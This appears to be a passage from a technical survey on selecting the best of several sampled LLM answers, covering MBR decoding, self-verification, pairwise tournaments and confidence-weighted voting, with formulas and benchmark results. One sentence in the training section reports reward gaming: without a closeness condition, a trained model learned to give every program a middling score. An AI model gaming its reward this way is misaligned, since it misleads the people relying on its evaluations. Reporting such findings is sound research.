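Translation metrics cannot compare two speeches or two explanations of a tax rule. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used language models as judges for such tasks. They drew 30 answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.3, from five Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The judges then scored these answers in two ways:

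1. For reranking, which the paper calls best-of-N, the judge read the prompt and one candidate and gave a score.
2. For MBR decoding, the judge also read another sample, which the prompt presented as a reference answer. The program repeated this with every sample as the reference and returned the candidate with the highest average score.

GPT-4o graded the returned answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Greedy decoding averaged 6.79 across the five generators. The table shows the average gain over greedy decoding for each of six judges.

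| Judge | Gain from reranking | Gain from MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7B | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.41 |

MBR decoding beat reranking in all thirty pairings of a judge with a generator. The larger judge in each family gave the larger MBR gain. Even so, the judges' MBR scores correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's ratings of the same candidates. On answers from Llama-3-8B, the rank correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.14.

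Utilities that involve no judge gained less. On MT-Bench, the average gain was 0.11 with ROUGE-1, 0.08 with BERTScore and 0.03 with SFR-Embedder, which turns a whole text into one embedding. Wu and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and measures how often GPT-4o prefers a model's answer to GPT-4's. Prometheus-2-7B raised this win rate by 3.6 percentage points as an MBR utility and by 1.7 as a reranker. ROUGE-1 raised it by 1.3 points and BERTScore by 1.5, but SFR-Embedder lowered it by 1.4. SFR-Embedder tended to pick longer answers, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it misses fine differences between answers with similar content. Not all embedders lower the win rate, since another one, Nomic, raised it by 1.6 points on the two models they tried it with.

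Some of the gain from MBR decoding without a judge may come from sampling rather than from agreement between samples, since the baseline is greedy decoding. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B, MBR decoding with ROUGE-1 gained 1.85 points on AlpacaEval. A single random sample gained 1.50 points on the same two models when each token was drawn from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least one half. This comparison is indirect because the pools for MBR decoding used different sampling settings, but it leaves open how much of the ROUGE-1 gain came from selecting among the samples.

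The results of a small human study were consistent with GPT-4o's grades. On 60 prompts, volunteers preferred Llama-2-70B's answer from MBR decoding with Prometheus 18 times, its greedy answer 10 times, and neither 32 times. For reranking, the counts were 13, 11 and 36. If MBR and greedy decoding were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur nearly one time in five, so the study is only a rough check on the automatic grades.

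Wu and colleagues then trained models on the results to improve their answers when they generate only one. For each prompt, they took the candidates with the highest and lowest MBR scores and trained the model to favour the higher-scoring one. After three rounds, a 13-billion-parameter model's greedy answers had improved from 5.85 to 6.75 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 6.56 after training on pairs chosen by reranking. Training with ROUGE-1 as the utility brought little improvement, so word overlap is a poor substitute for the judge here. It remains unclear from this result whether the judge helps by recognizing agreement or quality.

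### Separating agreement from judgment

A judge that reads both a candidate and a reference can give a high score because the two are alike or because the candidate is good. A simple model of its score has one term for each:

$$u(y, y') = a\,q(y) + b\,s(y, y')$$

Here q is the judge's opinion of candidate y on its own merits, s is the similarity between y and the reference y′, and a and b are weights. Averaging over the references gives

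$$\bar{u}(y) = a\,q(y) + b\,\bar{s}(y)$$

where the last term is the candidate's average similarity to the other samples. With b = 0, MBR decoding is the same as reranking, and with a = 0 it is a pure consensus method. The instructions that Wu and colleagues gave to the Llama-3 judges encourage both. They describe the reference as the best possible answer from a human expert and ask for answers that share its content and style, but the judge also reads the question and can mark down an answer for its own faults.

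Reranking also gives each candidate only one verdict, while MBR decoding gives it thirty, one for each reference. If the verdicts have independent random errors, averaging thirty of them makes the error about 5.5 times smaller (the square root of 30). Averaging also separates candidates that would otherwise tie, since Prometheus gives only whole-number scores from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding does better because judges are less reliable without a reference and because averaging smooths out their mistakes, but they don't test either explanation.

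An experiment could separate these effects by averaging thirty verdicts for each candidate, sampled at a temperature above zero so that they can differ, without showing the judge any reference. This control keeps the averaging and the number of judge calls but removes the comparison with other samples. If it matched MBR decoding, steadier verdicts would explain the advantage. If it did worse, the remaining difference would come from the references. A second control could ask the judge only whether two answers agree, not whether either is good, to test whether the references help by measuring agreement or by helping the judge assess quality.

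One result suggests that a scorer can do well without measuring agreement between answers. Reranking with Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that gives fine-grained scores to single answers, raised MT-Bench scores by 0.34, slightly more than the 0.28 from MBR decoding with Prometheus-2-7B. But Starling learned to score from other data, so its gain draws on information from outside the model being sampled.

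The same is true of most of the judges. Prometheus comes from a Mistral model and JudgeLM from the first generation of Llama models, and both had further training in evaluation. The two Llama-3 judges also judged another model's answers in all but two pairings.

| Model | Greedy | MBR with ROUGE-1 | MBR with BERTScore | Reranking by own verdicts | MBR with itself as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
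| Llama-3-8B | 7.54 | 7.63 | 7.52 | 7.60 | 7.80 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.29 | 8.31 | 8.42 | 8.35 | 8.52 |

Reranking by the model's own verdicts gained 0.06 in both cases, no more than the better of the two judge-free utilities. With only 80 conversations, differences this small could be due to chance. MBR decoding with the model as its own judge gained 0.26 and 0.23. The missing control matters most for these gains, which could reflect better use of the model's judgment or a better measure of agreement than word overlap.

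### Programs that give the same outputs

Wording is an even poorer guide to agreement between programs. Two programs with hardly a line in common may do the same thing, and changing a single character can make a program behave differently. In 2022, Shi and colleagues introduced MBR-Exec, a form of MBR decoding that compares what programs do. According to *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt* (Heineman, Dou and Xu, 2024), MBR-Exec runs every candidate on the same test cases and returns the program whose outputs agree most with those of the others.

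Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. One program removes duplicates, sorts the list and takes the second number from the top. Another scans the list and tracks the two largest distinct numbers. A third sorts the list but forgets to remove duplicates. For the list 3, 1, 2, all three return 2. For 5, 5, 4, the first two return 4 and the third returns 5. If programs count as agreeing only when their outputs match on every input, the first two form one group and the third is alone, so the rule returns one of the first two.

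The rule needs only test inputs, so no one has to know that 4 is the right output. But the inputs determine what counts as agreement, much as the utility does for text. If 3, 1, 2 were the only input, all three programs would be in one group and the rule could return the faulty one. And if most of the candidates did not handle duplicates, the rule would choose the wrong group on any set of inputs that revealed the difference.

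A gain from MBR-Exec comes from agreement among the samples and from the outputs of running the programs, which are evidence from outside the model. The method does not use the model's own verdict, unlike reranking in which the model reads and scores the programs.

Heineman and colleagues used MBR-Exec on HumanEval, with the examples in each problem's description as test cases. CodeLlama-13B solved 41.6% of the problems with 10 candidates, 43.3% with 20 and 48.8% with 100. Drawing the 20 candidates from several paraphrases of the problem instead of a single prompt raised its score from 43.3% to 48.2%, and GPT-4's from 81.7% to 82.9%. The selection rule stayed the same, so this extra gain comes from more varied candidates. Before comparing outputs, Heineman and colleagues discarded programs that were empty or did not compile. Such programs are certain to fail, so this step would raise accuracy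 even if the final choice were random.

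## Reranking by the model's own verdicts

A model can also judge its candidates by reading them, without outside evidence. The verdict can be a label, a score or a preference between two candidates, and the program can sample it once or several times.

### Labels, scores and comparisons

The simplest verdict is a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) prompted the model to act as a teacher and presented the candidate answer as a student's. They told it to consider whether the answer was accurate and complete and whether the reasoning was sound. The model wrote out its analysis and ended with one of the two labels.

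A label splits the pool into accepted and rejected candidates but doesn't rank the candidates within either group. If the model accepts five candidates out of eight, the program needs another rule to pick one of the five, such as choosing at random or taking the first one accepted. It also needs a rule for when the model rejects every candidate. In that case, *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) picks at random from the whole pool, while *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) counts the question as a failure.

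Scores allow a finer ranking than yes-or-no verdicts. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model read a problem and one solution, reason about it, and give a whole-number score from 1 to 10. For programs, they instructed the model to trace the code mentally on test cases. For math problems, they instructed it to grade only the final answer, using the reasoning to help judge whether that answer was trustworthy. They then selected the candidate with the highest score.

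With only ten possible scores, ties are common. Singh and colleagues' published rankings suggest that ties went to the candidate generated first. In one example, eight candidates numbered 0 to 7 ranked in the order 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 4, 2. If every candidate got the same score, this rule would return the first candidate, and reranking would be no more accurate than a single attempt.

A program can break many ties by using the probabilities the model assigns to each score. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a method that multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose the model gives candidate A a 10 with probability 0.8 and a 9 with probability 0.2, and gives candidate B a 10, a 9 and an 8 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The most likely score is 10 for both, but the expected scores are 9.8 and 9.5, so A ranks first. Huang and colleagues used the probability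 of "Yes" as a score, which can likewise separate candidates that get the same label.

In a comparison, the model gets the question and two candidates. Singh and colleagues asked it to rate both from 1 to 10 in the same reply. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie. Comparing every pair among sixteen candidates takes 120 matches. A knockout tournament takes only fifteen, but *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) points out that the result depends on the seeding, and one mistaken verdict can eliminate the only right answer. The order of the two candidates in the prompt can also affect the verdict, so a careful program would ask for both orders, which takes twice the compute.

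### How often an accepted answer is right

For labels, a short formula gives the accuracy of an accepted answer. Take one question on which each sample is right with probability p. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the probability that the model accepts a right answer, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is both right and accepted with probability p·TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

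$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

With p = 0.4, a hundred samples contain 40 right answers on average. A model with a TPR of 0.9 accepts 36 of them. If its FPR is 0.5, it also accepts 30 of the 60 wrong answers, so 36 of the 66 accepted answers (55%) are right. If its FPR is 0.2, it accepts 12 wrong answers, so 36 of the 48 accepted answers (75%) are right.

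In terms of odds, the formula means that acceptance multiplies the initial odds of a right answer, p to 1 − p, by TPR/FPR. Accepted answers are therefore more accurate than a random sample only if the model accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A model that accepts 99% of right answers and 99% of wrong ones rarely rejects a right answer, but its verdicts are useless for selection.

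When right answers are rare, reranking needs a very low FPR. At p = 0.05, a hundred samples almost certainly include a right answer. But with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the model accepts 4.5 right answers and 19 wrong ones on average, so an accepted answer is right only 19% of the time. Raising that to 75% with the same TPR would require an FPR below 1.6%.

In a small pool, accuracy also depends on what the program does when the model rejects every candidate. In the example with 75% accuracy, the model accepts 48% of samples, so it rejects all three candidates in a pool of three about 14% of the time. Accuracy is 64.5% if these cases count as failures and 65.5% if the program returns one of the rejected candidates. With ten candidates, the model rejects all of them only about 0.1% of the time, so the handling of these cases hardly affects accuracy. More samples then improve accuracy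 very little, because a random choice among accepted answers can't be more than 75% accurate on this question.

The false positive rate depends heavily on which model wrote the wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues had fifteen models judge answers from one another and from themselves. Most of the models accepted more than 70% of right answers from nearly every source, but the share of wrong answers they rejected varied much more. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If these rates held on every question, then even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every right answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer was right by only 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. In the individual cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong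 models built a consistent argument on an early mistake.

### Telling answers to the same question apart

The formula applies to one question at a time. Researchers often calculate acceptance rates over a whole benchmark instead, and these can look excellent even if the verdicts are useless for selecting an answer. Suppose a model answers two questions 100 times each and is right 90 times on the first and 10 times on the second. As a verifier, it accepts every answer to the first question and none to the second.

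| | First question | Second question | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 of 100 |
| Accuracy of a random sample | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Accuracy after selection | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Over both questions, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 10%. Of the 100 accepted answers, 90 are right, so precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) is 40 points higher than the solver's accuracy. But the verdicts provide no basis for preferring one answer over another on either question, so a program that must answer both can only choose at random, and its accuracy stays at 50%.

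The verdicts in this example identify the question that the model usually gets wrong. A program could use them to decline to answer or to ask a person for help. Choosing from a pool requires a different ability, telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. The same is true of scores, since adding three points to every candidate's score on one question changes the average but not the ranking.

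Pooling answers across questions can also hide a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the solver is right 90% of the time on the first question and 10% on the second. Suppose also that the model accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones on the first question, and 90% and 70% on the second. Only 36% of all accepted answers are right, 14 points below the solver's overall accuracy of 50%. Yet choosing among the accepted answers to each question raises accuracy to 96% on the first and 12.5% on the second.

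Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating the accuracy of the accepted answers for each question and averaging over questions. The verifier in the table would gain nothing by that measure. They also found that models accepted right answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, while the rate of rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. One likely reason is that a verifier often works out its own answer and rejects anything different, so it rejects more right answers on problems it can't solve. Accepted answers therefore come disproportionately from easy problems, which raises pooled precision without improving the choice of answer to any question.

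### Self-verification across 37 models

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. The tasks included logic puzzles, sudoku, matrix multiplication, math problems and questions about science and general knowledge. All 37 models answered questions, and the main analysis of verdicts covers the 21 that had gone through further training after learning to predict text. Lu and colleagues measured the usefulness of the verdicts by what they call verifier gain:

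$$\text{verifier gain} = \text{precision of accepted answers} - \text{solver accuracy}$$

The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from other models in the same family, and largest when the answers came from a different family. Better solvers did not gain more from checking themselves, and they accepted more of their own wrong answers. Self-verification added little on any type of task, though it helped more on math and logic problems than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one. The newest reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-verification, possibly because they already check their work while answering.

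Verifier gain uses pooled precision, so the two-question example applies to it. Lu and colleagues describe precision as the accuracy that a program would approach if it kept drawing answers until the verifier accepted one. This is true for a single question. Over a benchmark, however, the program returns one answer per question and weights every question equally, while pooled precision gives more weight to questions with many accepted answers. In the example, verifier gain would be 40 points, although resampling would gain nothing.

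Lu and colleagues also ran the resampling procedure itself, using twelve models in all 144 combinations of solver and verifier. The solver answered each question until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten attempts. If the verifier rejected all ten, the program kept the last one. The procedure returned one answer per question, so the test avoided the pooling problem. Verifier gain correlated with the accuracy actually gained, and more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This supports using verifier gain to compare pairs of models, but it does not show that the two gains were equal in size. A model judged its own answers in only 12 of the 144 combinations, so self-verification could depart from the trend without changing the correlation much.

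If models generally accept more answers on easy questions, pooling makes verdicts look better than they are, and the small gains from self-verification may be overestimates. The ranking of the three settings is harder to interpret. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points by checking its own answers, while its average gain over other families includes weaker solvers with more room to improve. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models also make errors that are harder for any verifier to detect, so a strong model has a harder time checking itself than checking weaker models. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards familiar reasoning, and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled the verifier's own. Both explanations could be true, and we can't separate them using the ranking alone.

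### A tournament between candidates

Singh and colleagues argue that models judge their own answers much better by comparing them than by scoring them one at a time. To limit the number of comparisons, they used a schedule modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records:

1. The model generates N candidates, usually 8 or 16, and the program sets a budget of one, two or three comparisons per candidate.
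2. The program pairs the candidates at random. It then arranges more matches until each candidate has met at least two opponents, if the budget allows, and prefers opponents with similar results so far.
3. In each match, the same model reads both candidates and rates them from 1 to 10. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.
4. The program updates each candidate's score, which is its average result, with more weight on decisive matches.
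5. It sorts the candidates by score and pairs those with the closest scores, and it repeats this until the budget runs out.
6. It returns the candidate with the highest score.

For ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the weight of a match and the resulting score are

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ 0.1\right), \qquad \mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is candidate i's result against j. Suppose a candidate wins one match by 9 to 3, loses another by 6 to 7 and ties a third. The weights are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.1, so its score is 0.82, although its unweighted average would be 0.5. This helps if a large difference in ratings means that the verdict is more reliable, which the method assumes.

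With 16 candidates and the largest budget, the program makes 48 of the 120 possible comparisons. On the 131 problems in LiveCodeBench-v6, GPT-OSS-20B reached 76.3% when the program chose the pairs and 72.5% when they were chosen at random. The difference is five problems, so most of the tournament's success probably comes from the comparisons themselves rather than from how the pairs are chosen.

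Comparisons do better partly because separate scores bunch together at the top. In one programming problem from Singh and colleagues, 4 of the 16 candidates were correct, but the model gave 12 candidates a score of 10 out of 10. Even if all four correct programs were among those 12, a random pick among them would be right only a third of the time, compared with a quarter for the whole pool. Selection by score returned a slow program that passed the examples but would exceed the time limit on large inputs. In the tournament, a faster, correct program won.

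Separate scores make reranking less accurate when they are too similar or too noisy within one question's pool of candidates. Singh and colleagues attribute the weakness of separate scores to the lack of a common scale, but a scale that shifts between questions doesn't affect reranking, which only compares candidates for the same question. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) reports a related problem, that separate judgments accepted too many wrong solutions. Mainly for this reason, they were 59% accurate on 500 pairs of solutions, while direct comparison was 86% accurate.

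With prompting alone, the tournament was substantially more accurate than separate scores on programming problems. On CodeContests, a set of contest problems, accuracy rose from 66.1% with separate scores to 73.3% with the tournament for GPT-OSS-20B, and from 39.4% to 46.1% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The tournament also did better for the same number of model calls. With 64 calls in total, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on the programming benchmarks with separate scores and about 45% with the tournament.

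The largest gain came on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench-v6, where the tournament raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 40.2% for a single sample to 63.9%. This 23.7-point gain is measured against a random sample, not against picking answers by separate scores. On easy problems, single samples were already right 99.3% of the time.

Singh and colleagues also tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote eight patches for each issue, then judged them using only the issue description and the proposed changes. The first patch resolved 26.3% of the issues, the patch that scored highest when each was judged separately resolved 28.3%, and the tournament winner resolved 33.3%. If ties did go to the earliest patch, separate scoring would often have selected the first one, which would help explain why it gained only two percentage points.

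In one issue, two patches added the same check to a plotting library, but one had an indentation error. Scoring each patch separately selected the faulty one, while comparing them in a tournament selected the correct one. Comparisons also have weaknesses. On an issue in the web framework Django, the tournament rejected a short, correct patch in favor of a long one that spanned two files and introduced new faults.

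None of these experiments compares the tournament with agreement between program outputs, as in MBR-Exec. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, about 40% of samples were correct, and correct programs give the same outputs. They could therefore form the largest group in many pools, and selecting from that group might give some of the 23.7-point gain without any verdicts. Agreement would probably fail in two of the printed examples. In one, the tournament found the only correct program among 16, which had no other correct program to agree with. In the other, the slow program may give the same outputs as the fast one on small inputs. Singh and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how common such cases are. Majority voting was available for math problems, but Singh and colleagues set it aside in a footnote as too limited in scope. The 10-point gain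 they report for GPT-OSS-20B on the math contest HMMT is relative to separate scores.

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare them at the same time. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Test cases determined which programs were correct, and the model's ratings earned a reward only when they were close to the truth. Without this condition, the model learned to give every program a middling score. The trained model reached 53.9% on LiveCodeBench-v5 with the tournament, compared with 47.4% for a version trained to score programs separately. The conference abstract of *V1* reports gains of 3.8 to 10 points over other training methods across programming, math and tasks without checkable answers.

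Unlike the prompted results, these figures aren't evidence of what the original model could judge, because the trained model learned from test cases which programs were right. Some of the improvement also came from better candidate programs. On CodeContests, the jointly trained model's single-sample accuracy was 8.7 points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs.

### Asking for the same verdict again

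Averaging several sampled verdicts on a candidate brings its score closer to the model's usual opinion of it, just as majority voting finds the model's usual answer. This can help or hurt the choice. Suppose the model accepts a right candidate in 70% of calls and a wrong one in 50%. With one verdict on each and ties broken by coin toss, the right candidate is chosen 60% of the time. With sixteen verdicts on each, it is chosen about 88% of the time, and with unlimited verdicts, always. If the two acceptance rates are swapped, the right candidate's chance of being chosen falls from 40% with one verdict to about 12% with sixteen, and eventually to zero.

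In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging sixteen evaluations raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, with later evaluations adding less. Averaging doesn't correct consistent errors, but it can break ties, which matters most when the scores are coarse. A single evaluation that used the probabilities of the different scores did as well as sixteen evaluations by a judge that gave coarse scores, so using the probabilities can separate candidates with much less computation.

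*FUSE* (2026) argues that repeated verdicts are redundant because averaging them does not change the mean verdict on right or wrong candidates. Balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which the model accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones) therefore stays the same. *FUSE* acknowledges that selection can still improve. In the example above, the mean acceptance rates stay at 70% and 50% while the right candidate's chance of being selected rises from 60% to 88%. *FUSE* also cites an earlier result in which five verdicts from a strong verifier typically selected no better than one. This would make sense if the verifier's verdicts on each candidate hardly varied between calls.

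A majority vote over labels loses information that an average keeps. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that majority voting barely helped models check proofs, because any single check is unlikely to notice an error. Rejecting a proof if any check found an error worked better. Suppose a check finds a real error 30% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct proofs. The table shows the effect of five independent checks when 40% of the proofs are correct.

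| Rule | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95% | 70% | 48% |
| Majority of five | over 99% | 84% | 44% |
| Reject if any of five finds a fault | 77% | 17% | 75% |

Taking the majority verdict makes the verdicts worse because most checks of a wrong proof miss the error. Wrong proofs still receive more rejections than right ones, however, and ranking the proofs by their average verdict would use this difference.

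Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, found much larger losses from majority voting. They had models check solutions to simple linear equations that were written by a program, not by the models themselves. Some solutions used valid but unusual steps, such as doubling both sides of the equation for no reason. On the set with unusual steps, GPT-OSS 20B correctly judged whether the final answer was right in 76.30% of cases with one verdict, but in 32.04% with a majority vote over seven. Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting reinforces mistakes that a model makes consistently.

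On the valid solutions with unusual steps, GPT-OSS 20B correctly judged the steps to be valid in only 24.44% of cases with one verdict, and a majority vote lowered this to 18.61%. This fits the explanation well, because voting is expected to reduce accuracy when most verdicts are wrong.

But voting alone can't explain the drop from 76.30% to 32.04%. A vote over seven verdicts is wrong only if at least four of them are wrong. If independent verdicts had been right 76.30% of the time on average, the vote would have been right at least 70% of the time, no matter how the errors were spread over the solutions. So the seven verdicts must have been less accurate than the single one, or more of the replies must have been unreadable, which counted as errors. The single verdict came from greedy decoding, while the seven were sampled at a temperature of 0.3. Comparing the vote's accuracy with the average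 accuracy of the same seven verdicts would measure the effect of voting alone.

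## Weighted votes and other mixtures

A program can count the answers in a pool and score them at the same time. In a weighted vote, each sample adds a weight $w_i$ to its answer's total instead of 1, and the program returns the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

With equal weights, this is majority voting. If one weight exceeds all the others combined, the program returns that sample's answer, as reranking does.

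Suppose three samples end in the answer 12 and have a weight of 0.4 each, while two end in 15 and have a weight of 1.4 each. The totals are 1.2 and 2.8, so the weighted vote picks 15, although an unweighted vote would pick 12. Over a benchmark, an unweighted vote may produce most of the gain that a weighted vote does. Only the gain beyond an unweighted vote on the same samples can come from the weights.

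### The best weights for independent voters

The weights in this example are the best ones for five voters of known reliability. Suppose the question has two possible answers, equally likely before anyone votes, and the voters err independently. The three who choose 12 are right 60% of the time, and the two who choose 15 are right 80% of the time. If 12 is right, these five votes have a probability of 0.6³ × 0.2², or 0.0086. If 15 is right, the probability is 0.4³ × 0.8², or 0.0410. That is 4.7 times as high, so 15 has an 83% chance of being right.

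A voter with reliability q multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by q/(1 − q). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and each voter's weight is then

$$w = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This gives a weight of 0.4 for a reliability of 60% and 1.4 for 80%. The weight is zero at 50% and negative below that, because a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the other answer.

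The scale of the weights can decide which answer wins. Adding up the reliabilities themselves would give 12 a total of 1.8 and 15 a total of 1.6, so 12 would win. In the earlier pool about the price of a coat, the verdict scores add up to 2.82 for the wrong answer, 96, and 2.32 for the right one, 100. If the program first converts each score to log-odds, the totals become 3.54 and 4.22, and the program returns 100.

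The formula assumes that votes are independent once we know which answer is right. Samples from one model break this assumption, even though the program draws each one separately. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on the easy four fifths of a set of two-answer questions and 10% of the time on the hard fifth, so its average reliability is 74%. If ten samples agree, the formula puts the odds that they are right at about 35,000 to 1. The true odds are 4 to 1, because the samples agree on the wrong answer to a hard question as often as they agree on the right answer to an easy one, and there are four easy questions for every hard one.

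Given the kind of question, the samples would be independent again. But they would all have the same reliability and therefore the same weight, so weighting could only determine whether the program follows the majority or reverses it. Weights can improve on that only if they depend on something that differs between samples of the same question.

### Verdicts as weights

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, used the model's own verdicts, a method they call confidence-informed self-consistency. After each sample, they asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer, either as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100. For a finer score, called P(True), they used the probability that the model gave to the reply "1". They then turned each score $c_i$ into a weight:

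$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/T)}$$

T controls how much the scores matter. A very large T gives a plain vote, and a T near zero returns the highest-scoring answer. Scores of 0.95 and 0.90 differ by 6%, but with T = 0.05 the higher one gets 2.7 times the weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T for each model and type of score using a tenth of the questions, whose answers they knew. The answer key therefore affected how strongly the scores counted, but not the scores themselves.

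They tested nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four benchmarks of math, general knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the average gain over a plain vote on the same samples, and how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question.

| Weight | Relative gain, 5 samples | Relative gain, 10 samples | Right answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply of 0 or 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
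| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 56.1% |
| P(True) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 62.3% |
| Probability of the response | 1.1% | 0.8% | 59.0% |

These are relative gains, so if a vote over ten samples were 70% accurate, weighting it by P(True) would raise that to about 70.8%. A plain vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match ten samples weighted by P(True), so the savings in computation are larger. Weighting by the probability of the response, which involves no verdict, gained more than weighting by either kind of stated rating and about 70% as much as weighting by P(True).

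Taubenfeld and colleagues also had two doctoral students read 90 responses without seeing the model's confidence. The students found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. This suggests the verdicts reflect something in the reasoning. But the model's check may be shallow, since one of the two faults that clearly went with low confidence was a final answer not among the options.

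Huang and colleagues got less consistent results with P(True). They weighted votes over an average budget of 16 responses from three small models on three benchmarks. Weighting by the original models' verdicts changed accuracy by −0.7 to +2.4 points, with an average gain of about 0.5. Training the models further to give these verdicts raised the average gain to about 0.7. That training taught each model to predict a score that combined its own confidence with the share of samples that gave the same answer. A trained verdict can therefore partly predict the vote, so the extra gain is weak evidence of better judgment.

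### Token probabilities as weights

A model computes token probabilities as it writes a response, and Taubenfeld and colleagues used their geometric mean as the probability of the response. This probability depends on wording as well as content, so an unusual phrase in a correct solution lowers it, while a mistake the model often makes may not. P(True) is also a token probability, but it is a verdict because the token is the model's reply to a question about a finished answer.

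Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that ranking responses by the probability of their tokens favoured ones that never reached an answer, often because the text repeated itself. They proposed a measure called self-certainty, which uses the probabilities of all the tokens that the model could have written. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the score at position i is

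$$c_i = -\log V - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token j at that position. The self-certainty of a response is the average score over its positions. With a vocabulary of four, a position where all tokens are equally likely scores 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. The more certain the model is about what to write next, the higher the score.

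A score such as self-certainty may still reflect some judgment by the model. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, an error in factoring a quadratic equation lowered self-certainty in later steps, even though the calculations in those steps were correct. But the model can be uncertain about its next word for many reasons, so an accuracy gain from using self-certainty does not show that the model has evaluated its answer.

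Kang and colleagues combined self-certainty with voting by ranking the N responses by self-certainty and giving the one at rank r a weight of $(N - r + 1)^p$. At p = 0, this is a plain vote. Suppose the top two of five samples share one answer and the other three share a different one. At p = 1, the top two win 9 to 6, but at p = 0.3 they lose 3.1 to 3.6.

On MATH with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weights raised accuracy from 58.60% to 59.08% with 8 samples and from 63.40% to 64.10% with 64. These figures slightly overstate the method's benefit because they use whichever of several values of p scored best on the test problems. Returning the response with the highest self-certainty gave only 56.70% with 64 samples. Averaging the scores for each answer, instead of adding them, gave 32.94%, because an answer that appeared once with a high score could beat one that appeared many times.

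Fu and colleagues' DeepConf scores particular parts of a response, such as its end or its least confident tenth. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) compared it with other weights on five reasoning models and four sets of hard math and science problems. They measured how often a right response scored higher than a wrong one to the same problem, where 50% is chance. Across the twenty combinations of model and problem set, DeepConf's score for the end of the response and P(True) both averaged 57%, ratings from 0 to 100 averaged 53%, and self-certainty averaged 51%.

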